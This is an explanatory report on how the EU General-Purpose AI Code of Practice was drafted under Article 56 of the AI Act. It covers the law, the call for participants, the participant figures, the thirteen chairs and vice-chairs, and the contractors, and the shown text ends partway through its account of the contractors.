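# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted: participants, procedure and legitimacy

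## What the Code is and what the AI Act says about who drafts it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of large AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after about a year of drafting. Thirteen independent experts wrote the drafts, and roughly a thousand participants commented on them. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission that also supervises the developers, ran the process. The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters address every developer of such models, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few with the most advanced ones (Euronews, 2025).

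Signing the Code is voluntary, but Euronews also reported that signatories could expect more legal certainty and non-signatories more scrutiny from the Commission. That puts fairly strong pressure on companies to sign, so it matters who drafted the Code. The AI Act contains very little on this subject.

### The duties behind the Code

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do many different kinds of task and that other companies can build into their own products. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, the document that invited people to join the drafting, gives the rule of thumb that such a model has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is trained on a large amount of data without human labelling. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A company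 that builds another firm's model into its own AI system is a downstream provider.

Article 53 applies to all providers, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and hand it to the authorities on request. They must also give downstream providers the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train their models.

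Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights that can spread through the many products built on one model. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

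Article 55 covers models with a very large reach in the EU market or with "high-impact capabilities". *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant provisions, explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the legislators presume systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold.

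These requirements are too general to settle how much testing is enough or when a provider has reduced a risk sufficiently, so somebody had to write the detail.

### Article 56, paragraph by paragraph

Neither the European Parliament nor the national governments had asked for a code in their opening positions on the Act. The idea of putting the detail in one emerged in the closed negotiations at the end of 2023, shortly after France, Germany and Italy had circulated an informal paper in favour of self-regulation for general-purpose AI models. Euronews (2024) credited Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge at the time, with suggesting a code modelled on the EU's 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation. Critics of such codes worry that companies will commit to the bare minimum and do it too late, and many auditors had a similar impression of the first disinformation code, from 2018.

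The Code's legal basis is Article 56 of the AI Act, which has nine paragraphs. Legislators changed paragraph 6 in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* shows the amended text. This account uses the wording in force during the drafting.

Under paragraph 1, the AI Office's job is to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes, taking international approaches into account. The legislators did not name the Office or anyone else as the drafter, in this paragraph or later ones.

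Paragraph 2 requires the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of Member State representatives, to aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It also lists topics, such as how detailed the training summary should be and how providers should identify and manage systemic risks.

Paragraph 3 is the only one about who takes part. The AI Office "may invite" all providers, along with the relevant national authorities, to participate in the drawing-up. Civil society organisations, industry, academia and others, such as downstream providers and independent experts, "may support the process". On this wording, no one has a right to take part, not even a provider. The paragraph also uses "participate" for providers and authorities but "support" for everyone else. The significance of that difference is unclear, because the Act defines neither verb and a person who sends in comments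 on a draft could plausibly be doing both.

Paragraph 4 comes closest to a demand for fairness. The AI Office and the AI Board must aim to ensure that codes have clear objectives and concrete commitments. They must also aim for codes that take "due account" of what everyone with a stake in the matter needs, and that covers the people whom the models affect. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a critical account of the drafting, quotes Article 56 as calling for the "involvement of all interested parties". Those words aren't in the article. The real ones set a weaker test, since drafters could in principle weigh the interests of illustrators without a single illustrator in the meeting. (Whether they'd do it well is another matter.)

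Paragraphs 5, 7 and 8 cover what happens after the Code is drafted. Signatories should report regularly on what they have done. The AI Office may invite all providers to sign, and those whose models carry no systemic risk can sign only the Article 53 part. The AI Office also encourages revisions, particularly as technical standards emerge.

Under paragraph 6, the AI Office and the AI Board assess whether a code covers the legal duties and publish this adequacy assessment. The original wording also allowed the Commission to approve the code by an implementing act.

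Paragraph 9 required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. This is probably the most forceful part of the article, because a provider that stalled risked ending up under rules over which it had much less influence.

Article 56 sets little else about the procedure. It has no rules on who writes the text, how many drafts there should be, how long people have to comment or whether anyone must answer them. It also doesn't provide for a vote, regulate conflicts of interest or require minutes to be published. The AI Office therefore chose nearly every feature of the procedure itself. In law, a reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so the office wasn't a neutral secretariat. The institution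 that convened the drafters would also judge their text and then supervise the companies that signed it.

### Relying on the Code is weaker than a presumption of conformity

EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the rule on how providers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet their duties. Until a harmonised standard exists, they "may rely on codes of practice". Complying with a harmonised standard carries more legal weight, because it gives them a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

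A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, most of the people who write these standards are industry experts, and a smaller share come from civil society and trade unions. So preferring standards to codes does not obviously mean preferring broader participation.

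Suppose the Commission suspects that a provider tested its model too lightly. If the provider followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Commission must presume that the testing was good enough unless it can show otherwise. If the provider followed the Code, it can offer that as recognised evidence, but the Commission may find the evidence insufficient. A provider that followed neither has to explain its own method.

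Adherence to the Code does not give signatories a "presumption of compliance", although MediaLaws, for instance, wrote that it does. The AI Office already distinguished adherence from such a presumption in its 2024 call, and the EU's legislators have since settled the point. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity.

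The gap was narrower in practice than on paper. When the Code came out, there was no harmonised standard for general-purpose models and the Commission hadn't asked for one, so the Code was the only ready-made tool available, even though it was the weaker one. Signing also had practical benefits. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories "streamlined compliance". A source told Euronews that signatories wouldn't have to comply fully on 2 August 2025, the day the duties began to apply. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that the Commission also takes commitments under a code into account in enforcement, including when it sets fines. None of this made signing a legal obligation, but it gave companies a strong incentive to sign.

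An implementing act would have gone much further. It is a binding measure that the Commission adopts so that a law applies uniformly across the Union, and it may not amend or supplement that law. The European Commission has used one to lay down procedures for evaluating general-purpose models and fining their providers. Under the original paragraph 6, such an act could approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". A committee of national representatives would first have voted on the Commission's draft. The Act contains no explanation of what general validity would mean for a company that hadn't signed. The most likely reading is that every company's compliance would have been judged only against the code, which would have made it hard to call the code voluntary.

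The European Union's 2026 amendment, which took effect on 27 July of that year, removed the power to approve codes by implementing act. It also clarified what counts as an "approved" code under Article 55. Previously, it was unclear whether the adequacy assessment was enough or whether approval required an implementing act. Now the assessment is enough, and the Commission makes it alone, after taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. The Commission can still write common rules under paragraph 9 if a code fails.

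### Who would draft: the dispute of June and July 2024

Article 56 left the drafting arrangements open, so the AI Office had to devise them, and it had nine months for the whole job. The press reported its first plan in the early summer of 2024. Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission’s rush to build codes of practice* described providers as "in the driver's seat". Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, reported on 2 July for the regulatory news service MLex that external consultants would manage the drafting. The notes to the PubAffairs Bruxelles podcast *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?* describe a plan for a consulting firm to do the drafting, with heavy involvement from the providers. Civil society groups quoted in the notes feared self-regulation and complained that they couldn't see how the AI Office worked.

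These accounts differ somewhat on who would have written the text, and a firm that manages a drafting process isn't necessarily the author. But they agree on who would and wouldn't have been closely involved in drafting it.

A group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped draft the AI Act, then wrote to the Commission. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reported the letter on 11 July. The lawmakers objected that the Commission meant to "initially involve only interested providers", who might then define the practices "on their own terms". They wanted companies, civil society and academia involved, and warned that giving dominant firms influence "in an isolated way" would produce a narrow and short-sighted result. The word "initially" suggests that the Commission planned to involve others later. The lawmakers were presumably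 worried that whoever wrote the first draft would set the terms for later ones.

The original plan probably would not have broken the law. Paragraph 3 allows the AI Office to invite providers and doesn't oblige it to invite anyone else. A code shaped only by providers might not have taken "due account" of everyone's interests under paragraph 4, but that test applies to the finished text. In ANSA's report, the lawmakers argued that the plan would produce a worse and less influential code but did not claim that it was illegal.

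Breton's answer became public the same day. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU’s AI Office to make open call for help*, reported that participation would rest on an open call, to which model providers, civil society organisations, academia, industry and copyright holders could all apply. The letter may have changed the Commission's mind, or the AI Office may already have been moving that way. MLex understood that the call could come as early as the following week, which would be quick for an office starting from nothing. Breton's promise was political and did not change Article 56, so a future AI Office could lawfully choose a narrower process.

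The call opened on 30 July 2024, alongside a public consultation, and lasted more than a week (European Commission, *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The plan was to finish the Code by April 2025. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), and the final text missed the legal deadline by more than two months.

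| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July 2024 | MLex reports that external consultants will manage the drafting |
| 11 July 2024 | News of the lawmakers' letter and of Breton's reply |
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office opens the call for participants and the public consultation |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 25 August 2024 | The call for participants closes |
| 30 September 2024 | First meeting of all participants |
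| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline passes without a finished Code |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 17 July 2025 | The AI Office invites providers to sign |

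## The call for participants and who was admitted

The call of 30 July 2024 gave applicants until 25 August, just under four weeks during the European summer holidays. Applicants filled in an online form, and the AI Office decided who was eligible. Those it admitted formed the Plenary, which met only online and had four thematic Working Groups. Participants could join any number of these groups. Academics and independent experts could also use the form to volunteer as chairs.

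Admission mattered because only participants could comment on the drafts, although the Commission published them for anyone to read. The European AI Office collected written comments on the first draft through a form, *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), where it said it would discard any response that didn't come from an eligible participant or an organisation's designated contact.

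### The tests for each category

The call required applicants to send evidence of their eligibility with the application form. The European AI Office checked this evidence along with public information about them. The eligibility criteria depended on the type of applicant.

| Applicant | Link to the EU | What else the applicant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | Existing or planned operations | A self-assessment, with evidence, that they met the AI Act's definition of a provider |
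| Downstream providers | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest, which the AI Office recognised if they could document that they built on such a model |
| Other industry organisations, such as trade associations | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest: the Code affected their members or activities, or had a direct link with them |
| Academics, independent experts and "related organisations with relevant expertise" | None | Expertise in the topic of at least one Working Group; academics and experts took part as individuals and did not represent their employers |
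| Other organisations, such as civil society and rightsholder groups | An establishment or physical presence | A legitimate interest, and proof that they represented a group the Code would affect |

All organisations also had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of organisations that try to influence its policies. The AI Office did not pay participants or chairs. A large company can give this sort of work to salaried policy staff. Civil society organisations often had only one or two people to follow the whole process, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence.

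"Operations" was a fairly loose term. A provider qualified if it already offered a model on the EU market or could show genuine steps towards doing so, such as releasing a model elsewhere and starting to set up a European office or appoint a legal representative. Downstream providers and industry organisations could qualify through an office, a partnership or a commercial agreement in the EU.

Providers judged for themselves whether they met the legal definition, subject to the AI Office's check. Recognised providers had more access than ordinary participants because they were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs.

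### Who got in more easily

Civil society and rightsholder groups faced the strictest tests. A software company from outside the EU could qualify with a contract in Europe or serious plans to open an office there. A digital rights group from outside the EU needed an existing presence in the EU and had to document whom it represented, for instance with its articles of association or membership records. Trade associations had to show that the Code concerned their members or their work, but the call set no separate test of how representative they were.

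The AI Office justified the geographical limits by arguing that the AI Act regulates the EU's internal market, so the Code affects civil society and rightsholder organisations only if they are present in the EU. This argument is reasonable for companies that want to sell into the EU but weaker for authors. An American writers' association with no European office may well have members whose books were used to train a model sold in Europe, and the Code has a chapter on copyright. Still, some limit was probably necessary, and European writers' groups could make many of the same points.

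The call encouraged organisations that didn't represent a wider group, including individual rightsholders, to work through a body that did, though a single downstream company could take part directly. Working through a body is practical because one association can tell the chairs nearly everything that a thousand photographers sending the same comment could. But an association has to agree on a position first, so a minority view among its members may never reach the drafters.

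Academics and experts could join most easily from abroad because they needed no connection to the EU. For example, a professor in California who had published on testing AI models could join. Foreign rights groups without a European office were excluded, though an expert on their staff might have been admitted as an individual. The call required candidates for chair to declare their interests but did not require this of ordinary experts, so it is hard to know how independent they were of their employers.

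The reference to "related organisations with relevant expertise" presumably gave foreign research institutes another way to take part without a presence in the EU. But the call doesn't explain how to tell such an institute from a civil society organisation, and a non-profit that studies AI risks could plausibly be either. For an American non-profit, the choice of category might have determined whether it was admitted.

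Public authorities were involved through separate channels. Member States followed the work through the AI Board, and the AI Office invited public bodies from around the world that work on the risks of general-purpose AI models to join as observers.

The Commission doesn't seem to have published how many applicants it refused, but the available numbers suggest that it refused few. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024), a press release of 24 September, reports that the call attracted almost 1,000 organisations and individuals. The Commission's web page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, puts the number of participants in the first meeting at nearly 1,000 and describes them as the eligible respondents to the call. Unless the Commission used these figures very loosely, most applicants were admitted. The eligibility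 conditions may have mainly affected groups that read them and never applied.

### The parallel consultation

The public consultation that opened on the same day had no such admission tests. The AI Office invited submissions from all stakeholders with relevant expertise, according to the form reproduced in *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain. A group that couldn't join the Plenary could still give its views once, before there was a draft.

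The AI Office extended the consultation's deadline from 10 to 18 September 2024, as the law firm Akin reported in *EU Extends Deadline to Participate in Development of General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). The consultation drew almost 430 submissions. The chairs were to base their first draft on them, and the AI Office also wanted to use them for its template for the public summary of training content.

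Few submissions came from the companies the Code was for. According to correspondence in Gorwa's *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, providers submitted 22 documents and public authorities submitted 11, about 5% and 3% of the total.

The AI Office presented initial results at the first Plenary on 30 September, twelve days after the consultation closed, and planned to publish results that autumn. According to CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements*, providers and other respondents disagreed over how much providers should disclose about training data. The other respondents wanted them to disclose sources such as licensed content and data scraped from the web, while providers were less inclined to share information about open datasets. The two groups also disagreed on strict risk measures such as third-party audits.

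Outsiders can't tell from such a summary who argued for what. In January 2025, Robert Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask the Commission for all the submissions. By then the chairs had published two drafts. Respondents had agreed that the Commission could publish their contributions. The Commission extended its deadline for replying and then missed the new one. Gorwa later narrowed the request to the 22 provider documents, and the Commission eventually replied with two batches of files.

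### How many people took part

The Commission has used at least three figures for the number of participants: nearly 1,000, over 1,000 and more than 1,400.

The lowest figure, nearly 1,000, dates from the autumn of 2024. It appears as the number of applicants and, in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), as the number of people who attended the first meeting. The Commission's process page counts Member State representatives and observers separately from the "nearly 1000 stakeholders", but further down it refers to more than 1,000 participants. Officials and observers, or a few late arrivals, could easily account for the difference. The "over 1,000 stakeholders" in the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) is consistent with this.

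The figure of 1,400 is harder to explain. The AI Office used it in a message thanking participants on the day the Code came out, and CEPIC, a picture industry association, reposted the message in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, attributes a similar number to the Commission but applies it only to the first round of drafting. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) also refers to more than 1,400 stakeholders.

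The most likely explanation is that the AI Office added the almost 430 consultation submissions to the almost 1,000 participants, which comes to about 1,400. That would also explain the link to the first round, since the consultation fed into the first draft. But it would double-count everyone who did both, including COMMUNIA. The AI Office may instead have counted every person an organisation put forward for a Working Group. The survey instructions in COMMUNIA (2024) show that an organisation could have several such representatives, although a single contact had to combine their views into one answer.

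About a thousand is the safer figure for people admitted, but fewer seem to have been active. The chairs wrote of "hundreds of participants" in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the AI Office said in its message that it had received more than 1,600 feedback responses over three drafts, an average of a little over 530 per draft.

Corporate Europe Observatory put the number of approved organisations at nearly 400, out of about 1,000 participants. The other 600 or so must have been academics and experts acting for themselves, or additional representatives of those organisations. The Commission's totals don't separate these two groups.

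### The claim that 11% represented civil society

The European Partnership for Democracy, a non-profit that works on democracy support, reported in *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (September 2025) that only 11% of participants represented civil society organisations and nearly half came from industry. It also complained about an ambiguous "other" category.

The European Partnership for Democracy names no source for these figures, and no published Commission breakdown seems to confirm them. They are plausible and may well come from the AI Office, which had the necessary data. Its survey on the first draft, for example, asked respondents to choose a stakeholder category.

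It is also unclear whether the percentages count organisations or people. If the thousand participants were 400 organisations with one representative each and 600 individual experts, industry could not have made up nearly half, because all the organisations together would be only 40%. So either the percentages refer to organisations alone, or many organisations had several people in the Plenary. The 11% for civil society would be about 44 organisations in the first case and about 110 people in the second.

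The "industry" category is also broad, and presumably includes downstream providers, which depend on model developers for information and may want the Code to require more of it. The developers were a small group. Corporate Europe Observatory found fifteen US companies on the reported list of those invited to the provider workshops and described them as nearly half the total. That implies a little over thirty providers, or less than a tenth of the approved organisations.

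Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right that developers were outnumbered. If the 11% figure refers to organisations, civil society organisations alone somewhat outnumbered providers. But the Plenary didn't vote on the text, so having more participants didn't by itself give any group control over it.

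### The missing list of participants

The call said only that the AI Office "might" publish the names of participating individuals and organisations. The Commission's process page linked to a document about the participating professional organisations, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published a list of the individuals.

The participants didn't get a full list of who was taking part either, at least not when they asked. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had requested one without success. She said that "if you don't know who is part of the group, you cannot coordinate." During meetings she wrote down every name she saw on the screen, and afterwards she looked the people up to find out whether they were like-minded.

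The AI Office must have had a list of participants, since it checked each applicant and admitted only eligible people to the meetings. Privacy would not be a very strong reason for withholding the list, because the call had warned applicants that their names might become public. The Office could also have asked for consent on the application form and left anyone who refused off the published list.

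Rightsholders needed a list of participants more than providers did, because providers met one another in their own workshops. The AI Office had told individual rightsholders to pool their views through representative bodies, and those bodies then had to find allies in the Plenary by copying names off a screen.

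## The chairs, vice-chairs and contractors who produced the text

Participants knew who was writing the drafts, although they struggled to find out who else was in the Plenary. On 30 September 2024, the day of the first meeting, the Commission named five chairs and eight vice-chairs and published a short biography of each (reposted by the EU policy website IEU Monitoring, 2024). The public knows much less about the work of the consortium of contractors that supported them.

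### The thirteen drafters

| Working Group | Name and role | Field | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair (transparency) | Human-centric AI | ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair (copyright) | Copyright and information law | Goethe University Frankfurt |
| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair (transparency) | Societal impact of general-purpose models | Stanford University |
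| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair (copyright) | Law of AI and digital technology | University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | AI for science and medicine | Medical University of Vienna |
| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Standards for the most advanced AI | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Systems design and model evaluation | Independent |
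| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Deep learning | Université de Montréal and Mila |
| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | AI policy | KIRA Center, Berlin |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | AI research | University of Cambridge (doctoral candidate) |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Technology policy | Stanford University |
| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | AI regulation | Center for a New American Security (adjunct fellow) |
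| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Technical AI governance | Stanford University (doctoral candidate) |

Bengio is the best known of them. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's large models. Schaake was a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019.

Working Group 1 covered two subjects and had a co-chair and a vice-chair for each, so the copyright text was mainly the work of two law professors, Peukert and Castets-Renard. In a document cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Most of the drafters, the nine outside Working Group 1, worked on the rules for models with systemic risk, which applied to only a handful of companies. Their part of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments, compared with 2 in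 the part for all providers.

These nine came largely from research and policy work on advanced AI. Rajkumar had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Zacherl had helped build its technical teams. Privitera led the writing of an international scientific report on AI safety that 30 countries supported, and Oliver sat on its advisory panel. They clearly knew the subject, but someone who wanted the Code to focus less on extreme risks and more on, say, discrimination might have preferred a different mix. Ziosi had worked on algorithmic bias during her doctorate, and nothing in the other eight biographies was closer to that topic.

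### How the AI Office chose them

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from the academics and experts who had volunteered, and the participants had no vote. The EU's disinformation code, which served the AI Office as a blueprint, had worked differently. Zenner and Kutterer (2024), in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, recalled that the Commission's disinformation team had "strong-armed" the participants into appointing an independent academic as chair. (Kai Zenner ran the office of a member of the European Parliament, and Cornelia Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati.)

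The European AI Office set three selection criteria in its call. Candidates needed expertise in the topics of at least one Working Group, which they could prove with publications, degrees or professional experience. They had to be able to do the job, with experience of similar tasks, such as moderating large discussions or summarising comments from many groups, and enough time for weekly work and some intensive periods between September 2024 and April 2025. They also had to be independent, with no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality.

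Their declarations had to cover both direct and indirect interests. The AI Office said that it "might" publish the declarations and CVs of those it appointed, and it used the same wording about the names of participants.

An OpenAI employee or a large shareholder in Google would presumably have failed the independence test. Past employment is less clear-cut. Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the Commission mentioned this in the announcement. A former job does not create a financial interest, but shares kept from it would. The phrase "other interest" could cover much more, such as a provider's grant to a candidate's university department or a candidate's strong public views on how strict the rules should be. The AI Office didn't define which interests would disqualify a candidate. It could hardly have excluded everyone with published views, because publications were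 one of the main ways to show expertise.

When the Commission announced the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, it listed the selection criteria as expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. The call had not mentioned the last two, although its list of criteria was open-ended. Five of the thirteen were women, including two of the five chairs.

A fee would have made the chairs and vice-chairs financially dependent on the Commission, which was a good reason not to pay them. But the lack of pay probably also limited the candidates to people whose employers would give them time for the work. Most of the thirteen worked or studied at universities, and according to their biographies, none came from a trade union, a consumer group or a small business.

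The AI Office had also planned to appoint one chair as a central coordinator, who would consolidate the drafts and keep the four groups' texts consistent. Zenner and Kutterer imagined a ninth person for this job, in addition to each group's chair and vice-chair. The September list contained no such post, and nobody signed the third draft under that title. The drafters seem to have shared coordination among themselves and with the AI Office, which had said it would work with them on consistency anyway. That may have given the AI Office somewhat more influence over how the parts fitted together.

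All thirteen people on the September list signed the third draft in March 2025, and each still held the same role.

### The lawmakers' concern about timing and international expertise

The appointments came later than expected. In late August, Zenner and Kutterer thought the AI Office would make them by mid-September. On 24 September, six days before the first Plenary, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission’s selection of chairs* that three European lawmakers were asking how the Commission was choosing the chairs. MLex understood that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process, presumably referring to Breton's resignation earlier that month. According to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the lawmakers questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the people who would lead the groups.

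The concern about timing was reasonable. The drafters had to work through more than 400 consultation submissions, agree on a structure and publish a first draft by 14 November, about six and a half weeks after the Commission announced their names. If the Commission had appointed them earlier, they could have started reading the submissions by 18 September, when the consultation closed.

The lawmakers' concern about international expertise was most likely that the AI Office would choose too few people from outside the EU. Zenner and Kutterer had already called for a significant number of them, arguing that many leading AI safety experts work outside the EU and that the AI Act requires the Code to take international approaches into account. They also thought that well-known international experts would make the Code more legitimate and easier for non-European companies to accept. But they wanted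 strong EU representation too, because the Code should reflect EU values.

The Commission in effect answered with the list itself, which gives a country next to each name. Ten of the thirteen appear as nationals of EU countries, Bengio and Rajkumar as Canadian, and Bommasani as American. But only Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and Privitera had their main institution in the EU, and three of the thirteen were at Stanford. The group therefore satisfied the wish for international expertise fairly well, although the AI Office could not recover the lost weeks.

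### Choosing between incompatible comments

Zenner and Kutterer called the chairs and vice-chairs the "de facto pen holders" and expected them to have a lot of influence. This was more accurate than the description in the AI Office's call, where the chairs' main task was to "synthesise" other participants' submissions, which sounds as if they would only organise content that others supplied. They were also to moderate discussions and help produce good drafts efficiently.

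Drafters can combine comments that are compatible. If one company asks for a standard form for documenting models and a university asks for clearer definitions, a draft can include both. But some comments in the consultation conflicted, such as those on third-party audits, which providers had resisted and other respondents wanted. A draft can require such audits, leave them out or require them only in certain cases, but under each option some respondents don't get everything they wanted.

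The AI Office gave the chairs little guidance on how to make such choices. It hoped that participants would find common ground, which it called essential for reaching consensus. With about a thousand participants, including both AI companies and the writers whose books they train on, consensus on the difficult points was never very likely, and there was no vote to settle disagreements. According to the call, the final Code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible while ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework". Under this standard, a drafter should reject a popular proposal that conflicts with the AI Act, but it doesn't help in choosing between two proposals that are both compatible with the Act, as most of the disputed ones probably were.

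For example, civil society groups wanted firm duties to protect fundamental rights, while Google and Microsoft wanted large-scale illegal discrimination removed from the list of risks that providers must always assess. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration" rather than combining the two positions.

The chairs published the seven principles they followed in the third draft, and most are broad. The Code should respect EU values, follow the AI Act and international approaches, and keep up with the technology. It should also be less demanding for small providers, support the wider AI safety community, and leave room for providers to find better methods of their own. The most detailed principle, proportionality to risk, requires each measure to be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it, and not excessively burdensome for providers.

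These principles narrow the choices but rarely settle them. For example, a drafter who trusts providers to test their own models properly will find outside audits unnecessary and therefore disproportionate. Others can apply the same principle correctly and disagree, because they doubt that providers will test properly. Some of the principles also conflict. Measures should be specific enough for providers to know exactly what to do, but the Code should also be flexible enough for rapid updates. The chairs acknowledged that they had to balance the two.

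They also relied on the assumption that only a small number of companies would have models with systemic risk. Information from the AI Office seemed to them to confirm this. The assumption matters because heavy duties are much easier to justify for a few very large companies than for dozens of small ones.

The chairs wrote that the literature on AI governance, industry best practice and international approaches had informed the draft, along with participants' submissions. They sometimes departed from the AI Office's own plans. The call had mentioned that the Code might contain "key performance indicators", which are numerical measures of a signatory's performance. The chairs left them out of the third draft, made the reporting commitments more precise instead, and told participants not to expect any indicators in the final version.

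In their opening statement, the chairs thanked participants for feedback that had led to "substantial changes", but did not say which comments had led to which changes. So a participant whose proposal had disappeared couldn't tell from the statement whether the chairs had rejected it, or why.

### How independent the drafters were of the AI Office

The European Commission published the drafts as the work of independent experts. The independence criterion mostly guarded against outside interests, such as companies, and didn't address the drafters' relationship with the AI Office. The Office had appointed them, worked with them throughout and would help to judge the result. According to the call, it would also supply the proposal that Working Group 2 would use as the basis for its list of systemic risks. The regulator therefore probably had considerable influence on the first version of that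 list, one of the most disputed parts of the Code.

However, the Commission had little formal power over the finished wording, as a later dispute about energy use showed. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about poor administration in EU institutions. Its *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that a member of the European Parliament complained about possible discrepancies between the AI Act's requirements and the Code. The Commission's position was that it could only find the Code adequate or inadequate and could not amend it.

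If the Commission disliked one paragraph, it had to accept it or reject the whole Code, a year's work. In practice, its officials had many chances to raise a problem with the chairs before the text was final. The Commission's formal position still mattered for small gaps, which nobody would consider worth rejecting the Code over. In October 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

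### Legal and standards experience

Another concern about the thirteen is that many had little experience of writing law or technical standards. Their biographies partly support this. The two law professors both worked on copyright. The announcement describes nobody in the three groups that wrote about systemic risk as a lawyer. Schaake had been a legislator for ten years. Anderljung had researched AI regulation and Ziosi had researched standards, but that is different from drafting them. No biography mentions a post in one of the European standards bodies.

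This could matter a lot, since companies and regulators would later read the Code almost like a law. Vague wording that would be a minor fault in a research paper could leave a provider unsure whether it complies with the Code. In March 2025, after two earlier drafts, the chairs wrote that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. The dispute about energy data may reflect the same problem, although experienced lawyers can leave gaps too.

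The Commission doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly, but its selection criteria offer a partial answer. The AI Office had asked for people who could understand "highly technical submissions". Very few people know how to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and few of those are also trained in legislative drafting. The AI Office also had officials who could check the text against the Act. Many candidates with experience in standards might have failed the test of independence, because industry experts dominate the bodies that write standards. It might have been better to add a legislative drafter to each group, since the call allowed for as many vice-chairs as the AI Office thought appropriate.

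### What the contractors did

Thirteen unpaid people could not easily have handled all the comments alone. The survey on the first draft drew 354 submissions. If participants had the two weeks for written comments promised in the call, the drafters had about three weeks left before they published the second draft on 19 December.

The AI Office had announced in the call that a contractor might help with "logistical and administrative tasks", such as consolidating comments and coordinating participants. Press reports in early July 2024 had described a larger role, with consultants managing the drafting. The job went to a consortium that had held a framework contract with the Commission since 2022. The French consultancy Wavestone led the work, alongside the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

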